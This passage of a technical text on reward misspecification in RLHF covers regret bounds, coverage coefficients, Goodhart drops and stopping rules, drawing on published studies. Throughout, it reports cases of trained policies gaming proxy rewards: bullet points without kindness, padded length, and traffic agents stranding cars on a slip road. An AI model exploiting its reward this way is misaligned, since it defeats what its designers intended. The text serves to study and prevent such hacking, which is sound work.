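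*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accurate predictions on the training distribution do not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimised policy produces. Optimisation favours whatever the proxy overrates, as with the Mirage reward. Common actions have enough data to correct these errors, so the large overestimates are mostly for rare actions.

### A rare action with an overestimated reward

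Suppose the data for the running example come from a reference policy that takes actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 50%, 49% and 1%. The true reward is (3, 2, 0). The reward model gives the correct rewards for the first two actions, but it was trained on few examples of action 3 and gives it a reward of 4.

The reward model's average error on the data is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, or about 1% of the range of the true reward. It correctly ranks 96% of randomly drawn pairs of data points that show different actions. But the learned reward (3, 2, 4) is highest for action 3, so the proxy-optimal policy always takes that action and loses 3, the entire range of the true reward.

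Making action 3 rarer improves every measurement without reducing the loss:

| Share of action 3 in the data | Average error | Chance that 1,000 test points miss action 3 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.004% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 37% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 0.0004 | 90% | 3 |

A test set that misses action 3 shows no error at all.

The loss appears gradually as optimisation increases. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With a 1% share of action 3, the true return rises from the reference policy's 2.48 to 2.82 for N = 4, because the method usually keeps action 1. With N = 100 it falls to 1.10, because the sample usually contains action 3. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy first rose with N and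 then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

### Which data distributions are safe

Low error does guarantee low regret if it is low enough for the data in question. Let E be the average absolute error and p the share of the rarest action. An action with share p contributes p times its error to E, so no error can exceed E/p. The three-bracket argument behind the 2ε/(1−γ) bound shows that the regret is at most the error on the truly best action plus the error on the action the proxy prefers. In a one-state problem this gives

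regret of the proxy-optimal policy ≤ E/p.

In the example, the bound is 0.04/0.01 = 4, which is not far above the actual loss of 3. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.3, the designer would need an average error of at most 0.003.

If a dataset includes every action, some level of average error is low enough for that dataset, but no single level works for all datasets, because the harmful action can always be rarer. A target such as "average error below 0.01" therefore means little unless the designer knows how rare the rarest relevant action is in the data.

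The next table shows, for three data distributions, how large the average error must be before the reward model can make action 2 optimal, which loses 1 in true reward, or action 3, which loses 3.

| Source of the data | Shares of the actions | Error that can make action 2 optimal | Error that can make action 3 optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 1 |
| Reference policy | 50%, 49%, 1% | 0.49 | 0.03 |
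| Near-expert | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The expert's data are the least safe because, although they show the best action most often, they contain almost no evidence that the other actions are worse. Uniform sampling gives the best protection against a total loss, but in an environment with many states it leaves little data for each state, and for a language model it would produce mostly meaningless text. With several states, the constant K in EPIC's regret bound takes the place of 1/p.

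### Errors that do not affect the choice

Error can be a bad guide for reasons other than poor coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of fitting a reward model to numerical ratings. Pointwise fitting trains the model to match each rating, while pairwise fitting trains it to match the differences between the ratings of responses to the same prompt.

They construct a case in which pointwise fitting selects the wrong reward no matter how many prompts the data include. The table shows this case in convenient units. Two equally common prompts, A and B, have two possible responses each, and the reward model must be one of two candidate rewards.

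| | A, response 1 | A, response 2 | B, response 1 | B, response 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | |
| True reward | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | |
| Candidate f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Candidate g | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

Response 1 is better by 1 for both prompts. Candidate f gets this difference exactly right but rates every response to prompt A 6 too low. Candidate g has a much smaller error but rates response 2 higher for both prompts, because response 2 appears mostly under prompt A, where all the ratings are high. No response is rare here, so uneven coverage is not the designer's problem.

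f's error is the same for both responses to a prompt, so subtracting the average error for each prompt removes it, much as value-adjusted levelling does. After this centring, the mean squared error is 0 for f and 1.69 for g, which ranks them correctly.

Lee and colleagues also tested the two methods on 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 responses to each from a small Llama model. Three existing reward models supplied the ratings and stood in for the true reward. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, pairwise fitting led to lower regret than pointwise fitting for all three, and with 512 it lowered regret by 10% to 24%. In a synthetic test, however, pointwise fitting had lower regret when the ratings didn't shift between prompts and the data rarely showed a good and a bad response to the same prompt.

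### Why regret of order √(Cε) is unavoidable

Centring removes the harmless part of the error but does not solve the problem of rare actions. To describe what remains, Lee and colleagues use two quantities:

- ε is the mean squared error of the reward, averaged over the prompts and responses in the data.
- C is the coverage coefficient. For a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, it is 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of that response, averaged over prompts.

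In the running example, the coverage coefficient C under the reference policy is 2 for always taking action 1 and 100 for always taking action 3. A larger C means worse coverage.

The square root appears because ε is an average of squared errors. Suppose the reward model is wrong by e on an action with share 1/C and right about everything else. Then ε = e²/C, so e = √(Cε). In the example, ε is 0.16 and C is 100, so e is √(100 × 0.16) = 4, the amount by which the model overrates action 3. Taking the root of ε converts squared error back into units of reward, and the error on the rare action can be at most √C times the typical error, √ε.

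The regret of the proxy-optimal policy has an upper bound of the same form, 2√((C−1)ε), where ε is the centred error and C now refers to the worst-covered actions that some candidate reward would make optimal. In the example, this bound is 7.9, which is more than the whole range but within a factor of three of the actual loss.

Could a cleverer way of learning from the same data do better? Lee and colleagues prove that in the worst case it cannot. For any C of at least 2 and any sufficiently small ε, they construct a problem with worst-case coverage C in which the best candidate reward has a mean squared error of exactly ε. Whatever method turns the data into a policy, there is some true reward for which its expected regret is at least

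(1/48) · [√(Cε) + R√(C log₂|F| / N)].

R is the largest possible reward, |F| is the number of candidate rewards and N is the number of ratings, which must be at least C log₂|F|. Collecting more ratings shrinks the second term but does not change the first.

The first term comes from half of the prompts in the construction. Each has two responses that every candidate reward rates equally, but the true reward of the rarer response, which has a share of 1/C, is higher or lower than the other's by g. Since only half of the prompts are like this, ε = g²/(2C), so g = √(2Cε). There are too many of these prompts for the ratings to show reliably whether the rarer response is better or worse on any one of them. A learner can therefore do little better than guess, and each wrong guess loses g in true reward.

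For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, C = 100, and ε = 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. Then g is 0.14. With the constant from the proof, which is better than the theorem's 1/48, the expected regret is at least 0.018, almost twice the typical error. With C = 2, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 0.0025.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and the number of prompts in its construction grows with the amount of data. It also doesn't imply that a small maximum error leads to a large regret. The first term is of the same order as the largest error in the construction, which is g and can't be inferred from the average error.

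Huang and colleagues proved a similar bound for a designer who has a fixed reward model and can draw any number of responses from a reference model. For any method and any C of at least 16, there are a true reward and a reward model with mean squared error ε for which the method earns at least ¼√(Cε) less true reward than some policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C. More computation therefore can't remove the loss either.

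C can be very large for long responses because it multiplies from word to word. If training makes each of 500 tokens (words or parts of words) just 2% more likely than before, the whole response becomes about 20,000 times more likely. With a typical error of 0.01, √(Cε) is then 1.4, which is more than the entire range of a reward between 0 and 1, so the average error alone guarantees nothing about the optimised model.

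### What regularisation changes

The upper bound uses the worst-covered actions because the proxy-optimal policy might take any of them. Lee and colleagues show that a pessimistic method needs less. It chooses the policy with the highest value of

learned reward − √((C(π) − 1)ε),

where C(π) is the coverage coefficient of the policy. Its regret is at most 2√((C\*−1)ε), where C\* is the coefficient of the truly optimal policy, so the data need to cover only good behaviour well.

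In the running example, this lowers the bound from 7.9 to 0.80. A deduction of 3.96 leaves action 3 with a value of 0.04, while action 1 still has 2.60, so the pessimistic policy takes action 1 and loses no true reward. However, the designer has to know ε or an upper limit on it, and Lee and colleagues note that a worst-case limit may be too crude to help.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a guarantee for learning from comparisons, and this guarantee also requires only partial coverage. Its method optimises the policy against an unfavourable reward model instead of the best-fitting one, and assumes that the true reward is among the candidate reward models.

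Penalising departures from the reference policy has a related effect, but it weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds the coverage coefficient, which measures how poorly the policy trained on the learned reward covers the policy that the true reward would have produced under the same penalty. If no error in the learned reward exceeds 1, the coefficient is at most e^(2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This bound is 7.4 for β = 1 and almost 500 million for β = 0.1.

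### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Developers usually judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model picks the response that people preferred. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how informative this measure is. It used each of two reward models to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. Both reward models write out their reasons before choosing a response.

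| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choice for the wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Right choice for the wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right choice for the wrong reason, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The learned reward rose steadily in both training runs. The average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving for the policy trained with Qwen3-14B but collapsed for the one trained with RRM-32B.

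Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct choices made for unsound reasons, whose share is shown in the last three rows. In their example, a user describes a presentation that went badly, and the reward model correctly scores the kinder response higher, but only because it has bullet points. A reward model like this can pass a benchmark in which the kinder responses also have bullet points, but a policy trained on it can produce bullet points without being kind.

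Training a reward model on the correct choices alone can make this worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 75.5%, but also raised the share of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues also required sound reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share fell to 29.2%. The policies they trained with such reward models also improved. The explanation is plausible, but the direct comparison involves only two reward models. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, although Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against people's.

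*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. Policies trained against a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise their scores by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models that scored higher on the RewardBench benchmark did not necessarily produce better policies, and their susceptibility to this kind of exploitation mattered more.

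A reward model's accuracy seems to predict results better when optimisation is light. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that its scores strongly predict how well reward models do in best-of-N sampling. In RLHF training, results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same base model. One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N can choose only among responses the original model produces, whereas training can move the policy well beyond them.

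Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tests versions of accuracy that weight each wrong ranking by its expected effect on training. These usually predict the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, but their correlation with it can still be weak.

### Learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning learns a reward from observed behaviour instead of ratings. The learner has to assume how people's behaviour depends on their reward, and Skalse and Abate stress that any such assumption will be partly wrong. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future by a fixed factor per step and are neutral towards risk, but studies of human behaviour suggest that both assumptions are often false.

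Some wrong assumptions about a demonstrator don't change how the learned reward ranks policies. In the Boltzmann-rational model, each action's probability is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run return and β measures how consistently the person chooses well. Suppose a demonstrator has the true reward (3, 2, 0) and β = 1, but the learner assumes β = 2. The learner infers half the true reward, (1.5, 1, 0), which ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The same holds for any two positive values of β in any environment, since only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour. However, the wrong scale matters if the designer later combines the learned reward with a penalty of fixed strength.

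A wrong discount factor is not harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* explains why with an environment in which the agent can go from start to finish directly or through an intermediate stop. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching the stop and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator discounts with γ = 0.95, while the learner assumes 0.9. One reward that fits the behaviour perfectly gives 37 for reaching the stop and −40 for moving on from it:

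- Under the assumed factor, the detour is worth 37 − 0.9 × 40 = 1, as the demonstrator's choices imply.
- Under the actual factor, it is worth 37 − 0.95 × 40 = −1, so the learned reward favours the direct route.

With even a tiny mistake in γ, the learner cannot count on a STARC distance below 0.5. This distance corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is far too large for a useful regret bound. The paper describes rewards at this distance as nearly perpendicular, but perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart.

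Wrong beliefs about the transition probabilities have the same consequence, because those probabilities determine which S′-redistributions are harmless. Suppose that on a slippery grid, choosing "right" moves the demonstrator right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. Both rewards give the corresponding leftward moves the negatives of these values. The demonstrator behaves identically under either reward, but without slipping, the better direction is right under the first and left under the second.

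Even with the correct behavioural model, a learner that has only a sample of behaviour can infer the wrong reward. With β = 1, a person with reward (0.03, 0.02, 0) takes the first action 33.8% of the time, and one with exactly the opposite reward takes it 32.9% of the time. A thousand observations aren't enough to tell them apart reliably. The paper proves that for this reason no continuous behavioural model is robust to small errors in the observed policy. Requiring a minimum size for the reward doesn't help, because adding 1 to all three rewards makes them large without changing the behaviour. Lower and upper limits on the size of the canonical reward would restore robustness in a finite environment, since they exclude people who are almost indifferent and people who almost never make mistakes.

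These are worst-case results, so a guarantee fails if even one pair of rewards violates it. A learner that prefers simple rewards would probably not infer 37 and −40 when 1 and 0 might fit almost as well. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still among them. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors but more accurate ones reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even though no theorem establishes how accurate it has to be.

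### What each measurement allows a designer to conclude

A designer can often show that training improved the true return without knowing the best possible policy. Centred errors average zero under the reference policy, so the same inequality that justifies pessimism gives

true improvement over the reference ≥ learned improvement − √((C(π) − 1)ε).

For a policy π that randomises, C(π) is the probability π gives a response divided by the probability the reference gives it, averaged over responses sampled from π.

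In the running example, the reference policy has a learned return of 2.52. Always taking action 1 raises it by 0.48, and the deduction is 0.40, so the true return must rise by at least 0.08. It actually rises by 0.52. Always taking action 3 raises the learned return by 1.48, but the deduction is 3.96, so the designer can't conclude that the true return rises. It falls by 2.48.

This suggests the following procedure:

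1. **Measure the centred squared error on new responses from the reference policy.** A low value supports using the reward to choose between policies close to the reference. It does not show that the reward is safe to optimise further. Ranking accuracy on a benchmark is weaker evidence and is useful mainly for drawing up a shortlist.
2. **Check which kinds of response the test data lack.** If a kind of response never appears among n ratings, its share could still be about 3/n at 95% confidence. An observed error of zero therefore needs an allowance for large errors on that share, and the designer should deliberately collect ratings of rare responses that the reward model scores highly.
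3. **After training, estimate C(π) and apply the inequality above.** A positive result shows a true improvement, as long as the estimates of ε and C(π) are reliable. A negative result leaves the question open.
4. **Collect true ratings of the optimised policy's own responses.** Their average estimates the policy's true return directly, however wrong the reward model is. In the example, a single rating of action 3 reveals a reward of 0 where the model predicted 4. The estimate applies only to the policy that produced the responses, so the designer has to repeat this after further training.
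5. **Compare those ratings with ratings of the best responses available from any source, such as experts.** If the experts do better, the difference is a lower bound on the regret. If they do not, some better policy may still exist, and an upper bound requires an assumption about how well the data cover it.
6. **For a reward inferred from behaviour, repeat the inference with other plausible discount factors and transition models.** A large STARC distance between the results means that the behaviour does not settle what the reward is. A small distance shows only that the assumptions tried make little difference.

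## Deciding when to stop optimising

Training can pass through better policies than the one it ends with. In the best-of-N example of the previous section, true return rose to 2.82 at N = 4, then fell to 1.10 at N = 100. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. The fall in true return from its peak to the end of training is called the Goodhart drop. A designer who could stop at the peak would avoid the drop without a better proxy.

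### Why true return rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop using the occupancy polytope. If training follows steepest ascent, it always moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this direction is r₁, the part of the proxy that affects the ranking of policies, so the path is a straight line. Moving along this line also raises the true return as long as the angle θ between r₁ and r₀, the corresponding part of the true reward, is below 90 degrees.

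Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action in some state has fallen to zero. It then turns and follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Moving in this direction may lower the true return.

In the running example, with true reward (3, 2, 0) and proxy (2, 3, 0), steepest ascent from the uniform policy goes through the following points.

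| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 |

At first, training moves probability from action 3, the worst action under both rewards, to the other two. Once action 3 has no probability left, training can raise the proxy return only by replacing action 1 with action 2, which lowers the true return by 0.4, or 13% of the range.

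The true return does not always fall after a turn. For it to fall, the angle between the two rewards must be larger than the angle between r₁ and the face's outward perpendicular. Here these angles are 38 and 19 degrees. The true reward must also lie on the other side of the perpendicular from the proxy. A true reward of (1, 3, 0) would meet the first condition, since it is 22 degrees from the proxy, but it lies on the same side, so the true return would rise from 2.2 to 3 along the edge.

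The risk of losing true reward grows as training continues, because the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment of the path to the next. If a later segment were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier segment to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier segment. The polytope is convex, so this line lies inside it, and steepest ascent would have followed it instead. The path therefore turns further away from the proxy reward r₁ as training continues, so it can more easily point away from the true reward r₀.

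The true return can also recover after a drop. For example, an agent might visit three states equally often whatever it does, with two actions in each. The proxy reward is higher for the first action than for the second by 3, 2 and 1 in the three states, while the true reward differs by 1, −1 and 1. Starting from the uniform policy, steepest ascent on the proxy makes the policy deterministic in the first state soonest, because the difference in proxy reward is largest there. The true return rises until then, falls until the policy is also deterministic in the second state, and then rises above its earlier peak. Stopping at the first peak would give up a third of the final gain in true return.

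Practical training methods follow steepest ascent only roughly. In Boltzmann-rational training, for example, the agent chooses actions using the model described earlier, and raising β increases optimisation. In the running example, this produces a curved path along which the true return peaks at 2.19 before falling to 2. One reader of the online summary by Karwowski and colleagues doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent in this space at all.

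### A rule based on the angle

Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but knows that it is within an angle θ of the proxy r₁. If the next move in the polytope is at an angle α to r₁, the true reward could be as far as α + θ from the move. A move lowers the return under any reward more than 90 degrees away from it, so this move might lower the true return exactly when α + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos α < sin θ.

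The designer can calculate cos α from the proxy alone. It equals the proxy gain divided by the length of the move and by |r₁|. This gives Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues. For any policies π_A and π_B with occupancy measures η_A and η_B, some reward within θ of the proxy ranks π_A strictly above π_B if and only if

[J₁(π_B) − J₁(π_A)] / |η_B − η_A| < |r₁| sin θ.

The stopping rule checks this inequality before each move and ends training the first time it holds. (The theorem as printed allows angles up to 180 degrees, but the formula is only right up to 90. Beyond that, sin θ shrinks although the set of possible true rewards keeps growing.)

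In the example, |r₁| is 2.16 and sin θ is 0.62, so the threshold is 1.34.

| Move | Proxy gain | Distance | Gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From uniform to (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.93 | 0.43 | 2.16 |
| From (0.4, 0.6, 0) to (0, 1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The designer therefore accepts the first move and rejects the second. Training stops with a true return of 2.4 and a regret of 0.6, compared with a regret of 1 at the proxy optimum. With Boltzmann-rational training, the same threshold stops the run at its peak true return of 2.19.

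The paper's pseudocode reverses the comparison, so implementations of the rule should use the inequality above. In the example, the pseudocode would reject the first move and leave the agent with the uniform policy.

### What the rule guarantees

No training step before the stop lowers the return under any reward within θ of the proxy. If θ is a valid bound, the true reward is one of these, so the true return never falls during training.

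In their Corollary 1, Karwowski and colleagues also state that the rule is optimal in the worst case, provided that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. This means that, of all the policies on the path, the one at which the rule stops has the highest minimum return across the possible true rewards of a given size. In the running example, that policy gains at least 0.73 over the uniform policy under every possible true reward, while always taking action 2 might gain only 0.33.

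The corollary is not exactly right for larger environments. A later move may lower the return only under rewards that have already gained a lot, while the worst-case gain (the smallest gain among all the possible rewards) still rises. This happens in the three-state example if θ is 17 degrees. The rule stops before the last segment, although completing it would raise the worst-case gain by about 2%. The guarantee that the true return never falls still holds.

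The stopping rule is optimal in the worst case, but it can lose a lot of true reward in other cases. If the true reward in the running example were (1, 3, 0), which is also within 38 degrees of the proxy, the rule would still stop at (0.4, 0.6, 0). The agent would get a true return of 2.2, whereas continued training would have reached 3.

Karwowski and colleagues bound the remaining regret. If both rewards have length 1, the regret is at most

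(diameter of the polytope) − (distance travelled) · cos θ.

No policy can be better than the starting policy by more than the diameter, and a run that stops at the first face has already gained the distance travelled times cos θ. Its regret is therefore at most the diameter minus that gain. In the running example, after rescaling, the bound is 2.3 per step, compared with an actual regret of 0.6 and a range of 3.

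The rule only chooses among the policies on one training path. To find the best worst-case policy overall, the designer can maximise a different objective:

J₁(π) − |r₁| tan θ · (the length of the part of η perpendicular to r₁).

The penalty discourages the agent from moving in directions that the proxy does not reward, since the true reward might penalise them. In the example, the perpendicular part is the policy's distance from the line through the uniform policy in the direction of r₁. The best policy is again (0.4, 0.6, 0), so the two methods give the same result if training starts from the uniform policy. If it starts from (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) instead, the stopping rule ends at (0.32, 0.68, 0), with a true return of 2.32, while the regularised objective still leads to 2.4.

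This objective is the minimum of many linear functions, so it is concave and every local maximum is a global one. In a large environment, however, the designer has to estimate the occupancy measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related method that trains the agent against the worst reward among possible true rewards that correlate with the proxy. It trains a classifier to estimate how the policy's occupancy measure differs from a reference and calculates the worst-case reward from that estimate.

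### How common drops are, and what stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments with up to 512 states. They drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by moving in steps from it towards the other. They trained policies on each proxy with increasing optimisation, using Boltzmann-rational training or a similar method that rewards randomness in the policy. Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% had a Goodhart drop.

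Proxies further from the true reward tended to have larger drops and earlier peaks. But the angle between the two rewards explained only 8% of the variation in drop size, presumably because the shape of the polytope matters too. Larger environments did not have noticeably larger or smaller drops.

No run had a drop with the stopping rule, but the rule often stopped far too early. The next table, for Boltzmann-rational training, shows how much true reward the rule lost compared with finishing the run. The last column gives the most it gained in any run.

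| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with a cliff | 44% | 42% | 4% |
| Gridworld with a rewarded path | 41% | 37% | 60% |
| Gridworld with random rewards | 31% | 22% | 20% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% | 45% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 42% |

These averages include the runs in which stopping helped, so in every type of environment the designer would have done better on average by never stopping. Even among runs with a drop, a straight-line fit suggests that stopping helped only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the range. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

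The losses were smaller for proxies close to the true reward, so designers with better proxies than the experiment's should expect to lose less. The experiment's proxies covered a wide range of angles, and some were nearly unrelated to the true reward. When θ is near 90 degrees, the threshold is nearly |r₁|, so almost any turn ends training.

A reader of the online summary expected the rule to stop training too early to be useful. In their example, an agent playing a Mario game gets a point for each step to the right. Early in training, the agent learns to move further, which also makes it more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits would rise at first. An agent that had to allow for this reward would have to stop training before it learned to jump over the first pit. Another reader replied that a bound on the angle can rule out rewards so opposed to the proxy. This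 is correct, but the rule's usefulness then depends on having a tight bound.

### If the angle is wrong

Overestimating θ may waste true reward but preserves the guarantee, whereas underestimating it can make the rule useless. In the running example, training stops at (0.4, 0.6, 0) for any assumed angle between 19 and 90 degrees. If the designer assumes 15 degrees, the threshold falls to 0.56, training continues to action 2, and the full drop in true reward occurs. Karwowski and colleagues confirm that with an invalid bound the drop can be as large as without the rule.

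John Wentworth raised a more fundamental objection in the discussion of the online summary. In the usual examples of Goodhart's law, the proxy is close to the true reward only in familiar situations. For instance, a bounty on dead snakes is a reasonable proxy for having fewer snakes until people start farming them. In that case no small θ is a valid bound.

One of the paper's authors agreed that two rewards can seem close on the available data and still be far apart by the paper's measure, which gives all states and actions equal weight. The learned reward (3, 2, 4) from the previous section is an example. If action 3 makes up 0.1% of the data and the designer weights each action by its share, the learned reward appears to be 14 degrees from the true reward (3, 2, 0). With equal weights, the angle is 131 degrees. A designer who used 14 degrees in the stopping rule would never stop early,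 and the true return would fall from 1.67 at the start to 1 at the first turn and 0 at the end.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data and the learning algorithm, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Neither is easy. In the Reacher experiment described earlier, sampling noise made the measured distance between two equivalent rewards correspond to an angle of about 53 degrees instead of zero. Overestimating the angle is the safer error, but for opposite rewards the estimate was too small.

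It may be more practical to improve the proxy when the rule calls for a stop. In the example, the only open question at the stopping point (0.4, 0.6, 0) is whether action 1 or action 2 is better. If experts compare the two, training can continue in the right direction. In the general procedure that Karwowski and colleagues describe, the designer obtains a better proxy, with a smaller bound on its angle, whenever the next move might lower the true return. They prove that training then reaches the true optimum after finitely many new proxies, as long as every bound is valid and the bounds shrink to zero.

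### Sudden collapses

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had studied the same pattern in more realistic simulations. They wrote nine proxies by hand for four environments: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, which is a different kind of optimisation pressure from longer training. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and for four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly when the network reached a certain size.

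In the traffic simulation, the true objective was to keep commutes short, and one proxy was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the motorway, slowing the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the cars on the motorway, which outnumbered them, never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the passengers on the slip road never reached their destinations.

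Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training in Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. True reward first rose with proxy reward and then fell. They had not counted this proxy among the five harmful ones, so a test with larger networks can miss a problem that longer training reveals.

A designer would have struggled to predict such a collapse. In most of the environments, the proxy and true returns of individual runs had a clear positive correlation, even for agents that were exploiting the proxy. Extrapolating from smaller agents wouldn't have worked either, since the change was abrupt. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they evaluated did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five test tasks.

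### Stopping rules that use other evidence

Without a bound on the angle, the proxy's learning curve is not enough to determine where to stop. In the running example, the true rewards (3, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 0) lead to identical proxy curves, but their best stopping points are (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0, 1, 0) respectively. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that refine a plan before acting. It constructs pairs of tasks in which the planner's estimated cost falls identically but the success rate peaks after different amounts of planning. Any rule that uses only the estimated cost must stop at the same point in both tasks, so it misses the peak success rate in at least one of them.

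Recent methods therefore measure the true reward, or something close to it, during training. The true reward may stay near its peak only briefly. In a language-model experiment from *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps of ordinary training. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

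*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a stopping rule for companies that run many training jobs at once. The rule ends a run when its score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeps the best version of the model. The paper compares this rule with stopping every run at a fixed point and with stopping when the training loss levels off. In its simulation, 60% of the RLHF runs overoptimised the proxy and the rest kept improving.

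| Stopping rule | Overoptimised runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped | Stopped runs that were overoptimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive falls in the score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |

The simulation favoured the rule because the evaluation score of each overoptimised run peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declined. A real run might recover after two falls, as the three-state example does after its drop. The rule also depends on frequent evaluation. It saved 24% of the planned computation with an evaluation after every 5% of training, but less than 1% with one after every 30%. The evaluation is also a proxy, so the rule cannot detect a problem that the evaluation doesn't measure.

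Choosing a stopping point is easier for methods such as best-of-N, which search among a model's responses without retraining it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for the search methods it studies, the expected true reward has at most one peak as the search intensifies. The designer can therefore measure the true reward on one set of samples and calculate where the peak occurs. The three-state example shows that training does not guarantee at most one peak.

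Designers can also look for signs of exploitation in the responses themselves. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. It then measures how far each response lies from the original model's responses in the reward model's internal representation. Across four language models, responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploiting the reward were clear outliers. The paper uses this distance as a penalty during training, not as a signal to stop. When GPT-4 compared responses from Llama2-7B policies, those trained with the penalty won more often than they lost against policies trained on a standard reward model, with or without a penalty for departing from the original model. Designers could also stop training once outliers become common. This would require no true rewards during training, but it could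 miss exploitation that resembles ordinary responses.

*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training starts, the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses will exploit the reward. The method learns from earlier runs how exploitation develops during training, because the policy's behaviour before training was not enough to predict this step. Other parts of the training set-up also affected when exploitation took over. A designer who used the prediction to decide when to stop would have to stop well before the predicted step, since by then half of the responses already exploit the reward.

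## Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

A stopping rule can only select a policy that training passes through. A designer who already has an acceptable policy, such as one that imitates people, can instead penalise the agent for departing from it. For example, language model developers routinely train a model to maximise a learned reward minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its responses and those of the starting model. How much this protects the true return depends on the distance measure used in the penalty and on how large the proxy's errors can be.

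### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary behaviour. On a normal road, for example, higher average speeds mean shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by calling a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if some proxy-optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

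This is far less strict than Skalse and colleagues' unhackability condition. The proxy can be wrong by any amount in states the reference policy rarely visits, and a result counts as hacking only if it is worse than the reference policy's.

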